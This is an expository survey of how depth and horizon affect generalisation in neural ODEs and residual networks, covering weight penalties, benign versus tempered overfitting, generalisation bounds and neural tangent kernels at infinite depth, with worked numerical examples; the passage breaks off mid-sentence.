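### A network that learns one number

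A small example shows how this affects predictions. The network has a single input, its state starts at x(0) = 0, and its equation is dx/dt = u, so each layer adds a number. The true answer is 1, but the training label is y = 1 + ε, where the noise ε has mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is the squared error and λ = 1.

To reach a final state m, the cheapest route is to move at a constant speed u = m/T, for which the penalty is λm²/T. Training therefore chooses m to minimise

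(m − y)² + λm²/T

Setting the derivative to zero gives m = s·y, where s = T/(T + λ). The network outputs a fraction s of its label, and this fraction approaches 1 as the horizon T grows.

The training error is (1 − s)²y². The average of y² over the noise is 2, so the mean training error is 2(1 − s)². The mean squared error against the true value is (1 − s)² + s². The first term is the squared bias from shrinking the answer towards zero, and the second is the variance from copying the noise.

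| Horizon T | Fraction s | Mean training error | Mean squared error against the truth | The same with a noiseless label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

The training error falls at every step. The error against the truth falls until T = 1, then rises towards 1, the variance of the noise. The population risk is the figure in the fourth column plus 1, because a fresh label has its own noise. The generalisation gap is exactly 2s, so it grows from 0.4 at the shortest horizon to 1.8 at the longest.

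With a noiseless label, a longer horizon always reduces the error, as the last column shows. In general, if the true value is g and the noise has variance σ², the best horizon is λg²/σ². Cutting the noise variance to a quarter of its value moves the best horizon from 1 to 4. More data has a similar effect. If the network learns from nine independent labels for the same input, their average has a noise variance of 1/9 and the best horizon is 9. Extending the horizon beyond 9 raises the error from 0.10 to at most 0.11.

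Splitting a horizon of 1 into a hundred steps of 0.01 leaves the output at y/2, so the harm in this example comes entirely from the longer horizon, not from the number of layers.

Raising λ in proportion to T removes the effect. With λ = T, the fraction s is 1/2 and the error is 0.50 at every horizon. The same holds for any network that meets the homogeneity condition. If λ = cT for some constant c, the penalty in the rescaled objective, which has a horizon of 1, is cT/T = c, so the training problem and its solutions are the same at every horizon. In a residual network with full-size blocks, this means doubling λ whenever the number of blocks doubles. An experiment that adds such blocks at a fixed λ changes both the depth and the effective penalty, so it can't separate their effects on the test error.

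### The case for the smallest weights

Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues conclude from their theorem that adding layers brings the training error close to zero "without overfitting", because the network does so with the smallest possible weights, which move the states through the layers with as little oscillation as possible. They suggest keeping λ fixed and lengthening the horizon, which is the opposite of the correction above.

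Researchers have proved explicit error bounds for linear models and ordinary multilayer networks fitted with the smallest weights, or with the largest margin between classes. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues therefore have some reason to hope that similar bounds hold for neural ODEs, but they list this as an open question.

Small weights alone are not enough for good predictions. In the one-number network, every exact fit, including the one with the smallest weights, outputs y with its noise. The network has only one input, so it cannot fit the noise there and predict well elsewhere.

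*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee for deep networks. A training method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss on any input, and stability implies a small generalisation gap. The paper derives stability for the exact fit with the smallest weights under three conditions: a network with bounded weights can express the data, the fitted network contains a stable smaller network, and at least one of the fitted network's layers has a weight matrix of low stable rank, meaning it acts mainly along a few directions.

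Such a guarantee of a small gap between training error and population risk can't hold for a network that fits noisy labels exactly. With label noise of variance σ², every predictor has a squared-error risk of at least σ². An exact fit has zero training error, so its gap is at least σ², and the method that produced it is not stable. For noisy data, the useful comparison is between the exact fit and the best possible predictor.

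### When fitting noise is harmless

Linear regression gives the clearest account of when an exact fit to noisy labels does little damage, known as benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the smallest coefficients that fit n noisy examples exactly. They found that the damage depends on how the inputs vary, which can be a lot in some directions and only slightly in others.

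Suppose that k strong directions stand out from the rest. The harm from noise, meaning the extra squared error beyond the best possible, is then, up to constant factors,

σ² · (k/n + n/R)

R is the effective number of weak directions, defined as the square of their total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. If they all have the same variance, R equals the number of weak directions. The formula holds only if their total variance is more than about n times the variance of the strongest one.

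With 1,000 examples whose inputs have 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, the harm is about σ² · (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000), or 2% of the noise variance. Spreading the same total variance over only 5,000 weak directions raises the estimate to 21%.

The weak directions matter because each training example has its own pattern across them, almost unrelated to any other example's. The smallest-weight fit can absorb the error in a label by adding a little weight along that example's pattern. This hardly changes the prediction for a new input, because the new input has a different pattern.

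The total variance of the weak directions must also be limited. In the example, their variances add up to 10, far below the 1,000 training examples. If the total were too large, the smallest-weight fit would spread the true relation over the weak directions too and fail to reproduce it on new inputs. This happened in the equal-variance model described earlier, where a very large linear model did no better than always predicting zero.

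For inputs with infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only in a narrow range of cases, when the variances along those directions shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

How the size of the weights is measured also matters. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extended the analysis beyond the sum of squares, partly because popular optimisers such as Adam favour solutions that are small by other measures. They found benign overfitting for many such measures under similar conditions, with few strong directions and many weak ones. It can fail badly for the sum of absolute values. For example, when the entries of the inputs take two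 opposite values at random, the harm from noise grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of examples. The penalty of Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues uses squares, the more favourable case, but applies to a neural network's weights rather than a linear model's coefficients.

### Tempered overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts training methods by how their risk changes as the number of examples grows without limit. The risk of a benign method approaches the lowest possible value. The risk of a tempered method settles at a constant above that value, and the risk of a catastrophic method grows without bound or, in classification, becomes as bad as guessing. Most networks seem to fall into the tempered category.

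They worked out the three cases for kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. It has a penalty of its own, the ridge parameter. The similarity measure also ranks patterns by how easily the method learns them, and what matters is how fast this ease falls off down the list. If it falls as i^(−α) for the i-th pattern, with α > 1, Mallinar and colleagues found:

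- With a positive ridge, the test error approaches σ², the best possible, so the method is benign.
- With no ridge, the test error approaches α · σ², so the method is tempered.

If the ease of learning falls off much faster than any such power, removing the ridge penalty makes the method overfit catastrophically. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but its predictions closely matched the simulations.

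For the neural tangent kernel, the similarity measure that describes very wide ReLU networks, α is (d + 1)/d for inputs with d dimensions. An exact fit then has a test error of 2σ² in one dimension and 1.1σ² in ten, so fitting the noise adds only a tenth as much error in ten dimensions.

The ridge corresponds to λ/T in a neural ODE. If the analogy holds, a moderate horizon matches the benign case, while letting the horizon go to infinity at a fixed λ removes the ridge and leaves tempered overfitting at best. Neural ODEs are not kernel regressions in general, so the analogy is only a heuristic. The result also holds for a fixed ridge and a loss summed over examples, whereas Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues average the loss, so the matching value of λ/T shrinks as the number of examples grows.

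Mallinar and colleagues also trained wide residual networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles), with a share of the labels flipped, until the networks fitted every label. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, roughly one for one in their classification experiments, and the harm persisted as the training set grew. Many earlier proofs of benign overfitting assume that the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, but the number of dimensions in a photograph stays fixed as the training set grows.

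Later theory mostly agrees that functions fitting noisy data exactly keep some error. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) studied the smoothest functions that pass through every noisy data point, measuring smoothness by the size of the functions' derivatives. They proved that, for a range of smoothness measures and a fixed input dimension, the excess error of such functions stays above a positive constant however many examples there are. The result also covers functions that are only approximately the smoothest.

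Their proof uses the fact that a smooth function that passes through a wrong label cannot return to the true value at once, so it is also wrong in a small region around that point. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the volume of each region but doubles the number of regions, so the total volume where the function is wrong does not shrink. This weakens the argument that a fit with little oscillation must generalise well, although the proof's measure of smoothness is not the size of a neural ODE's weights.

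*Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of deep networks that fit corrupted labels exactly. When a constant share of the labels is wrong, the bound stops falling at a level roughly proportional to that share, however much data there is. The true error could be lower, but the result is consistent with tempered overfitting. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), which is closest to the one-number network, proves that in linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, stopping short of an exact fit lowers the error when the labels are noisy but not when they are clean. This is compatible with benign overfitting, because an exact fit can be nearly as good as the best predictor and still be slightly worse than a penalised one.

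### Blocks with two or more trained matrices

The λ/T result depends on the form of the blocks. Many residual blocks multiply the state by one trained matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and multiply by a second trained matrix. Doubling both matrices multiplies the output by four, so the block is homogeneous of degree 2. To absorb the factor T in the rescaled equation, each matrix needs to grow only by a factor of √T. The squared weights are then T times as large but act for 1/T of the time, so the penalty does not change.

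Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues show that their proof fails for such blocks, because no way of dividing the factor T between the two matrices makes both penalties shrink. Assuming ReLUs between the matrices and no bias terms or normalisation, the same calculation gives the following pattern for blocks with any number of matrices.

| Trained matrices per block | Growth of each matrix when rescaled to a horizon of 1 | Effective penalty | Effective penalty at T = 8 |
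|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | λ/T | λ/8 |
| 2 | T^(1/2) | λ | λ |
| 3 | T^(1/3) | λ · T^(1/3) | 2λ |

A longer horizon strengthens the penalty when each block has three matrices. The residual networks of He and colleagues have two or three trained layers in each block, so the λ/T argument does not explain why their 1,202-layer network had a higher test error than their 110-layer one. These networks also use batch normalisation, which cancels a change in the scale of the weights before it, and Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues leave batch normalisation for later work.

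Even with one matrix per block, some conditions apply. If the nonlinear function acts after the matrix, as in dx/dt = σ(wx + b), it must be homogeneous, which is true of the ReLU but not of S-shaped functions such as tanh. For this form, the penalty also includes the rate at which the weights change from layer to layer. Rescaling divides that part by T³ instead of T, so the bound on the training error still holds but the exact λ/T equivalence does not. The final map from the last state to the answer must stay fixed, because a penalty on its weights would not shrink with the horizon. The loss must also apply only at the end. With a loss at every layer, a long horizon instead produces a turnpike, a long stretch that the optimal trajectory spends near a steady state (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*).

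The theorem also concerns the weights that minimise the objective over all possible choices, and gradient descent may not find them, just as it failed to find good weights for the deep plain networks of He and colleagues. Without a weight penalty, there is nothing for a longer horizon to weaken. Which exact fit training reaches then depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and when training stops, since stopping early can itself act as a penalty.

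## How depth enters generalisation bounds and sensitivity to inputs

Small weights help on unseen inputs only if they constrain the network's predictions. Generalisation bounds are theorems that guarantee such constraints. Some of these guarantees weaken quickly as layers are added, while in others depth does not appear.

### What a bound promises

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap. In its usual form, one picks a small failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples, every predictor F in some class then satisfies

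R(F) ≤ R̂(F) + (complexity of the class)/√n + (a small term that depends on δ)

The complexity term is there because training chooses F after seeing the data.

The simplest case is a class of N functions with a loss between 0 and 1. For one fixed function, the chance that the training error falls short of the risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the N functions is at most N times larger. Setting that equal to δ gives

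gap ≤ √(ln(N/δ) / (2n))

A network with W weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, can compute at most 2^(32W) different functions. The 20-layer residual network of He and colleagues had 0.27 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images, so a bound based on this count limits the gap between its training error and its error on unseen inputs to about 7.7. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so researchers call this bound vacuous, meaning true but useless. If a bound rises with depth, the guarantee gets weaker, but the gap itself may rise, fall or stay the same.

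### Counting weights and layers

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the oldest measure of complexity for classifiers. It is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not all on one line, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. The gap between error on the training data and error on unseen inputs is at most of order √(VC dimension / n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples.

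Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between

c · W · L · log(W/L) and C · W · L · log W

for some constants c and C. Spreading the same number of weights over twice as many layers therefore roughly doubles the capacity. If the width stays fixed, W grows with L as well, and doubling the depth roughly quadruples it. The depth factor comes from the nonlinear function. With step functions, which jump between constant values, the VC dimension is of order W · log W whatever the depth.

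The proof of the lower bound on VC dimension uses the extra layers to read labels stored in the weights. A single weight can store many labels in its binary digits, so that 0.1011 stores the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first layer selects the right weight for the input, and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time until they reach the right label. A deeper network can read more digits, but only if its weights are more precise. A network with W weights of 32 bits each cannot have a VC dimension above 32W, however deep it is. Nothing suggests that ordinary training finds weights that store labels in this way.

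In the upper bound, each weight counts once for every layer from its own to the output, so in a 50-layer network a weight in the first layer counts 50 times as much as one in the last.

The formula is a poor guide to test error in real networks. In the experiments of He and colleagues, W · L rose by a factor of 35, from 5.4 million at 20 layers to 187 million at 110 layers, while test error fell.

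### Norms that multiply from layer to layer

A second family of bounds replaces the number of weights with their size. Most of these bounds use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Each training input gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the function in the class whose outputs best match the signs is selected. The Rademacher complexity is the average of sign times output for that function, over the inputs and over many random draws of the signs. It is zero for a class that contains only one function, and 1 for a class of functions with outputs of ±1 that can match every pattern of signs.

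Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, showed that for ReLU networks this complexity is at most

2^(L−1) · (product of the layers' norms) · (complexity of a linear predictor)

where the norm of a layer can be the square root of the sum of its squared weights, known as the Frobenius norm. At 50 layers, the first factor is about 560 trillion.

The factor of 2^L comes largely from the method of proof, which peels off one layer at a time and introduces a factor of 2 each time it removes the nonlinear function. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) does the peeling inside a logarithm, where the factors of 2 add instead of multiplying. This reduces 2^L to roughly √L.

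The bounds still contain the product of the layer norms. According to *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), limiting the sum of squared weights, the quantity in the usual weight penalty, still leaves an exponential dependence on depth. If the squared weights in a network of L layers add up to S, the product is largest when all layers have equal norms, and it is then (S/L)^(L/2). With S = 40, the product can reach 20 in a 2-layer network and 1,024 in a 10-layer one, but only 1 in a 40-layer one. The product can therefore keep growing exponentially with depth only if S also grows, as it does when each new layer adds weights of the usual size.

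Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms limits how much a ReLU network can increase the distance between two inputs. Their bound multiplies this product by a correction for how far the weights are from a reference point, such as their starting values, and divides it by the margin, which is how much the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score.

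The product depends heavily on how the norm of each layer changes with depth:

| Layers | Product if every layer has norm 1.1 | Product if every layer has norm 1 + 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 2.70 |

The middle column describes residual blocks whose corrections have norm 0.1 at every depth, so adding blocks lengthens the horizon. The product in this column is 5,300 times larger at 100 layers than at 10. Because the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, offsetting this increase would take about 28 million times as many examples. In the last column, the steps become finer over a fixed horizon as depth grows, as in the earlier toy network, and the product stays below e at any depth.

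The product of the layers' spectral norms can also greatly overstate how much the network stretches distances. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives bounds containing the same kind of product for residual and ordinary networks. According to the paper, a modified loss function can remove the exponential dependence on depth.

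### Bounds for very deep residual networks

Golowich and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend explicitly on depth. It requires that the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and the ratio of that product to the product of their spectral norms, both stay bounded as layers are added. The bound shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times for a bound that shrinks as 1/√n.

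Marion (2023) points out in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks* that residual networks do not meet the first condition. A residual layer is close to the identity matrix, which does not stretch its input but has a Frobenius norm of √d for a state of d numbers. For a width of 30 and 100 layers, the product of these norms is roughly 30⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁴.

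Marion's own bound is for networks of the form

x(k+1) = x(k) + (1/L) · w(k+1) · σ(x(k))

which have a horizon of 1. It makes two assumptions about the weights. The absolute values of the entries in each matrix must add up to at most R, and no entry may change by more than K/L from one layer to the next. The gap is then at most of order

B · d · √(log(R·d·n)/n) + B · d² · √K / n^(1/4)

where B grows exponentially with R. The depth L has disappeared, and R and K have taken its place. If all layers share the same weights, K is zero and the second term vanishes.

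The second assumption is less natural, because standard training starts every layer from independent random weights, so neighbouring matrices differ by an amount that does not shrink with depth. K is then proportional to L, and the bound grows as √L again. Marion avoids this by starting from weights that vary smoothly from layer to layer.

The bound is far too loose to be informative, even without its second term. Suppose R = 1, inputs and answers have size at most 1, the loss changes no faster than the prediction, the width is 30 and there are 60,000 examples. With Marion's constants, the first term is then about 41, but the loss can't exceed 3.7.

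Marion also trained 1,000-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks whose weights changed more from layer to layer had a larger gap. However, the networks compared had trained for between 1 and 30 passes over the data, and longer training could have increased both the weight changes and the gap. In a more direct test, Marion added a penalty on the differences between neighbouring layers. This reduced the gap but did not improve the test loss, so the fit to the training data must have worsened.

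Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, remove the condition on neighbouring layers for networks of finite depth and recover the faster 1/√n rate. Their blocks have two weight matrices each and a step of T/L. The main term of their bound does not depend on L, but it contains the factor

exp(2T·b²)

where b limits the size of the weights and σ never stretches distances. With b = 1, this factor is 7.4 at a horizon of 1 and about 163,000 at a horizon of 6. But a longer horizon need not mean a larger bound, since a network can also use smaller weights. As the previous section showed, a block with two matrices computes the same function over a horizon T times as long if each matrix shrinks by √T. The product T·b² then stays the same.

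They also tested their result at fixed horizons of 6 and 8 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The measured gap did not grow as they increased the number of layers in each of four stages from 3 to 24 at the shorter horizon and from 4 to 32 at the longer. The curves for 12 and 24 layers largely overlapped, and test accuracy levelled off. This supports the idea that finer steps are harmless, but two neighbouring horizons provide little evidence about the exponential dependence on T.

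Verma and Kumar (2025), in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, allow a general nonlinear f, provided that it stretches distances between states by at most a fixed factor and the weights change smoothly over the horizon T. Their bound is proportional to √(T·V·d^(3/2)/n), where V is an upper limit on the size of the state and grows exponentially with T. They describe the bound as independent of width, although it depends on the state dimension d.

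The proof counts the paths that a state can trace over time, but generalisation depends on how many functions from inputs to outputs the network can compute. The paper does not explain how limiting the paths also limits the functions. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured generalisation gap rose with how strongly f can stretch distances. These measurements come from successive stages of training, so training time could again explain part of the pattern.

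### How far two inputs can move apart

The exponentials in these bounds come from an estimate of how quickly two inputs can separate. Consider a neural ODE dx/dt = w(t)·σ(x) + b(t), where σ never stretches distances. Let D(t) be the distance between the states of two inputs at time t. The term b(t) is the same for both, so it cancels. The weights can stretch the remaining difference by at most their spectral norm |w(t)|, so

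dD/dt ≤ |w(t)| · D(t)

Dividing by D and integrating gives Grönwall's inequality:

D(T) ≤ D(0) · exp(∫₀ᵀ |w(t)| dt)

In a residual network, each block multiplies the distance by at most 1 + Δt·|w|, which is less than exp(Δt·|w|), so the same limit holds.

A long horizon does not by itself make a network sensitive. If the weights keep a norm of 1 as the horizon T grows, the limit on how much the network can stretch differences between inputs is e at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 10. If the norm shrinks like 1/T, its integral over the horizon stays the same, and so does the limit. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues prove that weights that shrink like 1/T can fit a training set exactly if there are no more examples than state dimensions, the inputs start close enough to their target states, and those targets satisfy an independence condition. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each,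 so meeting the first condition would take a state of at least 50,000 dimensions.

Some training sets require a large integral at any horizon. Read in reverse, Grönwall's inequality gives the lower limit that the previous section used for two nearby inputs with different labels:

∫₀ᵀ |w(t)| dt ≥ ln(D(T)/D(0))

Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues state this for the pair of training examples that needs the most stretching. If σ stretches distances by up to a factor κ, the right-hand side should be divided by κ. Their printed version multiplies by κ, but this makes no difference for the ReLU or tanh, where κ = 1.

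A longer horizon lowers the weight penalty needed to separate such a pair, but it does not lower this limit on the integral. The network must still stretch the distance between the two inputs just as much, so the fit is no less steep between them.

Grönwall's inequality gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, and the true value can be much lower. For dx/dt = −x over a horizon of 5, the limit is growth by a factor of 148, but distances between solutions shrink to 0.7% of their initial size.

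### Why bounds are weak evidence

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with the labels replaced by random ones. The networks still reached zero training error, although random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy can be no better than chance (10% with ten classes). The networks could also fit images made of random noise. The same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels.

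A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, where the gap is 90 percentage points. It can't guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels, so it can't explain why deep networks generalise or predict when extra layers will harm them.

Bounds that depend on the trained weights can avoid this problem. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, and found that the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalisation gap. The norms therefore carry some information about how hard the data are to fit, but this does not show that they can correctly compare networks of different depths.

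Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raise a deeper objection. Most of the bounds above rely on uniform convergence, meaning they limit the largest difference between training error and population risk over a whole class of predictors. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a wide network to tell apart points on two nested spheres in a high-dimensional space, and it classified new points well. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new set was as typical a sample as the original, but the network misclassified nearly all of it.

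Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) describe trained networks that have low test error but misclassify almost every point in a specially constructed sample. A two-sided uniform convergence bound must cover these networks and samples, so it has to allow a gap close to 1 between test error and sample error, even if the class contains only the networks that training actually produces. The paper also reports that weight norms can grow so fast with the number of training examples that norm-based bounds get worse with more data, while the test error improves.

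Bounds also do poorly at comparing architectures. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, report that earlier measures fail to rank architectures by how well they generalise on a given task. They propose a measure based on how much each layer's training matters. In an 18-layer ResNet, they reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, keeping the others as trained. Resetting most layers hardly changed the training error, but resetting a few raised it substantially.

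Their measure, criticality, is low for a layer if its weights can move most of the way back to their starting values, and can also tolerate random noise, without raising the training error much. The criticality μ of a network is the sum over its layers. Leaving out smaller terms, their bound on the gap is

√(μ / (4n))

With 50,000 examples, a guarantee of 10 percentage points requires μ to be below about 2,000. Depth enters only through the sum, so an extra layer that could return to its starting weights adds almost nothing to it. Chatterji and colleagues report that criticality ranks architectures better than earlier measures do. To apply the bound to the trained network itself, they must assume that moving its weights back towards their starting values and adding noise never improves the test error. They conjecture that this holds for realistic data and ordinary training, but do not prove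 it.

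## What a very deep and very wide network computes

For extremely wide networks, theory gives a formula for the trained network's predictions, whereas a generalisation bound only limits how badly a network can do on unseen inputs. The formula contains the depth, so one can calculate how extra layers change the predictions.

### Prediction by similarity

Suppose a gradient step adjusts the weights to correct a network's output on one training example x′. The step also changes the output f(x) on any other input x, by an amount proportional to

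K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w)

K is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so it measures how similar the two inputs are. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named it the neural tangent kernel in 2018. They proved that the kernel stays fixed during training as the width grows to infinity, provided the weights are suitably scaled. This happens because a very wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly.

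With K fixed, the result of training follows from linear algebra. If the network trains to the end on the squared error, its prediction, averaged over random starting weights, is

f(x) = a₁ · K(x, x₁) + … + aₙ · K(x, xₙ)

where the coefficients a₁ to aₙ are the ones that make the formula reproduce every training label. The network predicts by weighted similarity to its training examples. The architecture, including the depth, determines K before training starts, and the labels affect only the coefficients.

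### ReLU networks with ever more layers

Take a fully connected ReLU network, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer before, and inputs of length 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the states of two different inputs. Each layer, at its random starting weights, replaces ρ with

h(ρ) = ρ/2 + (ρ · arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²))/π

Two unrelated inputs start with a correlation of ρ = 0, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation keeps rising towards 1 with depth, so the states of all inputs become nearly parallel.

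The kernel also depends on the gradients, which preserve a little more of the difference between inputs. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, scale K so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. They prove that the similarity of any two different inputs then tends to 1/4, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/L. At large L, ρ is about 1 − 44/L², where the slope of h is about 1 − 3/L. Each layer multiplies the unscaled kernel by that slope and adds about 1. The unscaled kernel grows like kL, so k = 1 − 3k, which gives k = 1/4.

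If K is 1 for identical inputs and 1/4 for all others, the prediction formula gives, for every input outside the training set,

f(x) = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3)

With 60 planes labelled +1 and 40 trucks labelled −1, the output is 20/103, or about 0.19, for every new picture. The network still reproduces all 100 training labels, but its output for new pictures reflects only which class was more common. At finite depth L, the similarities still differ by amounts of order 1/L, so information is lost gradually as depth increases.

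### Planes and trucks

Nichani and colleagues tested this with the convolutional version of the kernel, which describes image networks with infinitely many channels. They took 250 planes and 250 trucks from CIFAR-10 and computed the exact-fit predictions of ReLU networks of increasing depth. This removes complications of their ResNet experiments such as random starting weights and batch normalisation. It also rules out any failure to train, because the formula fits every training label at every depth.

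Test loss fell with depth up to a point and then rose. The same happened with two ways of handling the image border and with the fully connected kernel. For the fully connected kernel, the rise at very large depth is expected, because with equal numbers of planes and trucks, labelled +1 and −1, its limiting prediction is zero for every new picture. The experiment also shows that there is a best depth before that limit. The data set is tiny because the kernel needs too much computation at large depths with more examples.

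### The linear theory of depth

To get formulas for the best depth, Nichani and colleagues removed the nonlinear function. The kernel then has the form

K(x, x′) = xᵀ Θ x′

where Θ is a matrix with one entry for each pair of pixels. Θ(i, j) sets how much the product of pixel i in one image and pixel j in the other counts towards their similarity. For a one-dimensional strip of pixels and filters covering three neighbours, each extra layer changes Θ by

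new Θ(i, j) = Θ(i − 1, j − 1) + Θ(i, j) + Θ(i + 1, j + 1)

up to an overall constant, which has no effect on an exact fit. With zero padding, the network treats pixels beyond the border as zeros, and so are the entries of Θ outside the matrix.

The starting matrix Θ depends on how the network ends. A pooling network averages each channel over all positions before its output. Every entry of its Θ starts at 1, so at depth zero the network can compare two images only by their total brightness. A flattening network gives each position its own output weight, and its Θ starts as the identity matrix.

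The recursion never mixes entries with different distances i − j. In a strip of four pixels, the entries on the main diagonal eventually grow by a factor of 2.62 per layer, and the entries for adjacent pixels by 2.41. The relative weight of adjacent pairs therefore drops by about 8% per layer, and less than 2% remains after 50 layers. The weight of more distant pairs drops faster. In the limit only the diagonal remains, with weights sin(π/5), sin(2π/5), sin(3π/5) and sin(4π/5), or 0.59, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.59. This kernel reweights single pixels and ignores the correlations between them, so it compares photographs poorly.

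At intermediate depth, the kernel of a pooling network falls between using only total brightness and treating each pixel in isolation, so it combines pixels over a neighbourhood of limited size. Nichani and colleagues expect the best depth to make this neighbourhood match the scale of the patterns in the images. The diagonal limit can take thousands of layers to reach. In a strip of 32 pixels, for example, adjacent pairs lose only about 0.02% of their relative weight per layer.

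How Θ changes the test error depends on the data. Suppose that y = β · x + noise, where the noise has variance σ², the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and there are n examples of p pixels, with n < p. Nichani and colleagues split the excess risk into squared bias and variance, and found a different ideal Θ for each:

- The variance is at least σ² · n/(p − n − 1). It reaches this minimum only if Θ is proportional to the inverse of Σ, which evens out the strong and weak directions of the data.
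- The bias shrinks, or at least never grows, as Θ moves towards ββᵀ, a kernel that compares two images only by their true answers.

Adding layers changes Θ, which may come closest to the two ideals at different depths. The depth with the lowest total risk is then a compromise between them, and it shifts towards the depth with the lowest variance as the labels get noisier.

One simulation, with 20 pixels and 10 examples, used a Σ whose inverse matched Θ at depth 50, and the variance was lowest at that depth. This confirms the algebra, but the choice of Σ had set the best depth in advance. A test on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST is more informative. It treated 100 images as the whole population and used a β that fitted them exactly. Each of 20 trials trained on 10 images, and the loss was averaged over the trials. The average loss was U-shaped in depth, with its minimum near the depth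 where Θ was best aligned with β. The labels had no noise, so this tests only the bias.

The linear theory can't explain all of the results on planes and trucks. With circular padding, where the strip wraps around at its ends, each layer only multiplies both starting matrices by 3, so the kernel is the same at every depth. But the ReLU kernel with circular padding also had a U-shaped test loss. That experiment used flattening networks, for which Θ starts as the identity and stays diagonal, so in the linear theory extra layers never affect correlations between pixels. The collapse of all ReLU similarities towards one value is a more likely cause of the rise in test loss.

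### When infinite depth gives a good classifier

The ReLU limit is useless for predicting numbers, but a classifier needs only the sign of the output. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023) show in *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification* that the sign can stay informative even as the output shrinks to zero. They studied fully connected networks without bias terms, with two classes labelled +1 and −1. What an infinitely deep network computes depends on the activation function φ, the nonlinear function applied at each unit, through the average value and average slope of φ when its input follows a standard normal distribution.

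| Activation function | Average value | Average slope | Infinitely deep classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid | not 0 | any | majority vote over the whole training set |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | 0 | 0 | label of the nearest training example |
| sine, tanh, some cubics | 0 | not 0 | vote weighted by about 1/distance^α |

The exponent α controls how strongly the weighted vote favours nearby training examples. Suppose one example at distance 0.1 is a plane and six at distance 0.2 are trucks. With α = 2, the plane gets a weight of 100 and the trucks 150 in total, so the answer is "truck". With α = 4, the weights are 10,000 and 3,750, and the answer is "plane".

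Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that the classifier is consistent when α equals the dimension d of the data. Consistent means that its error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows. If A is the average slope and B the average squared slope, then

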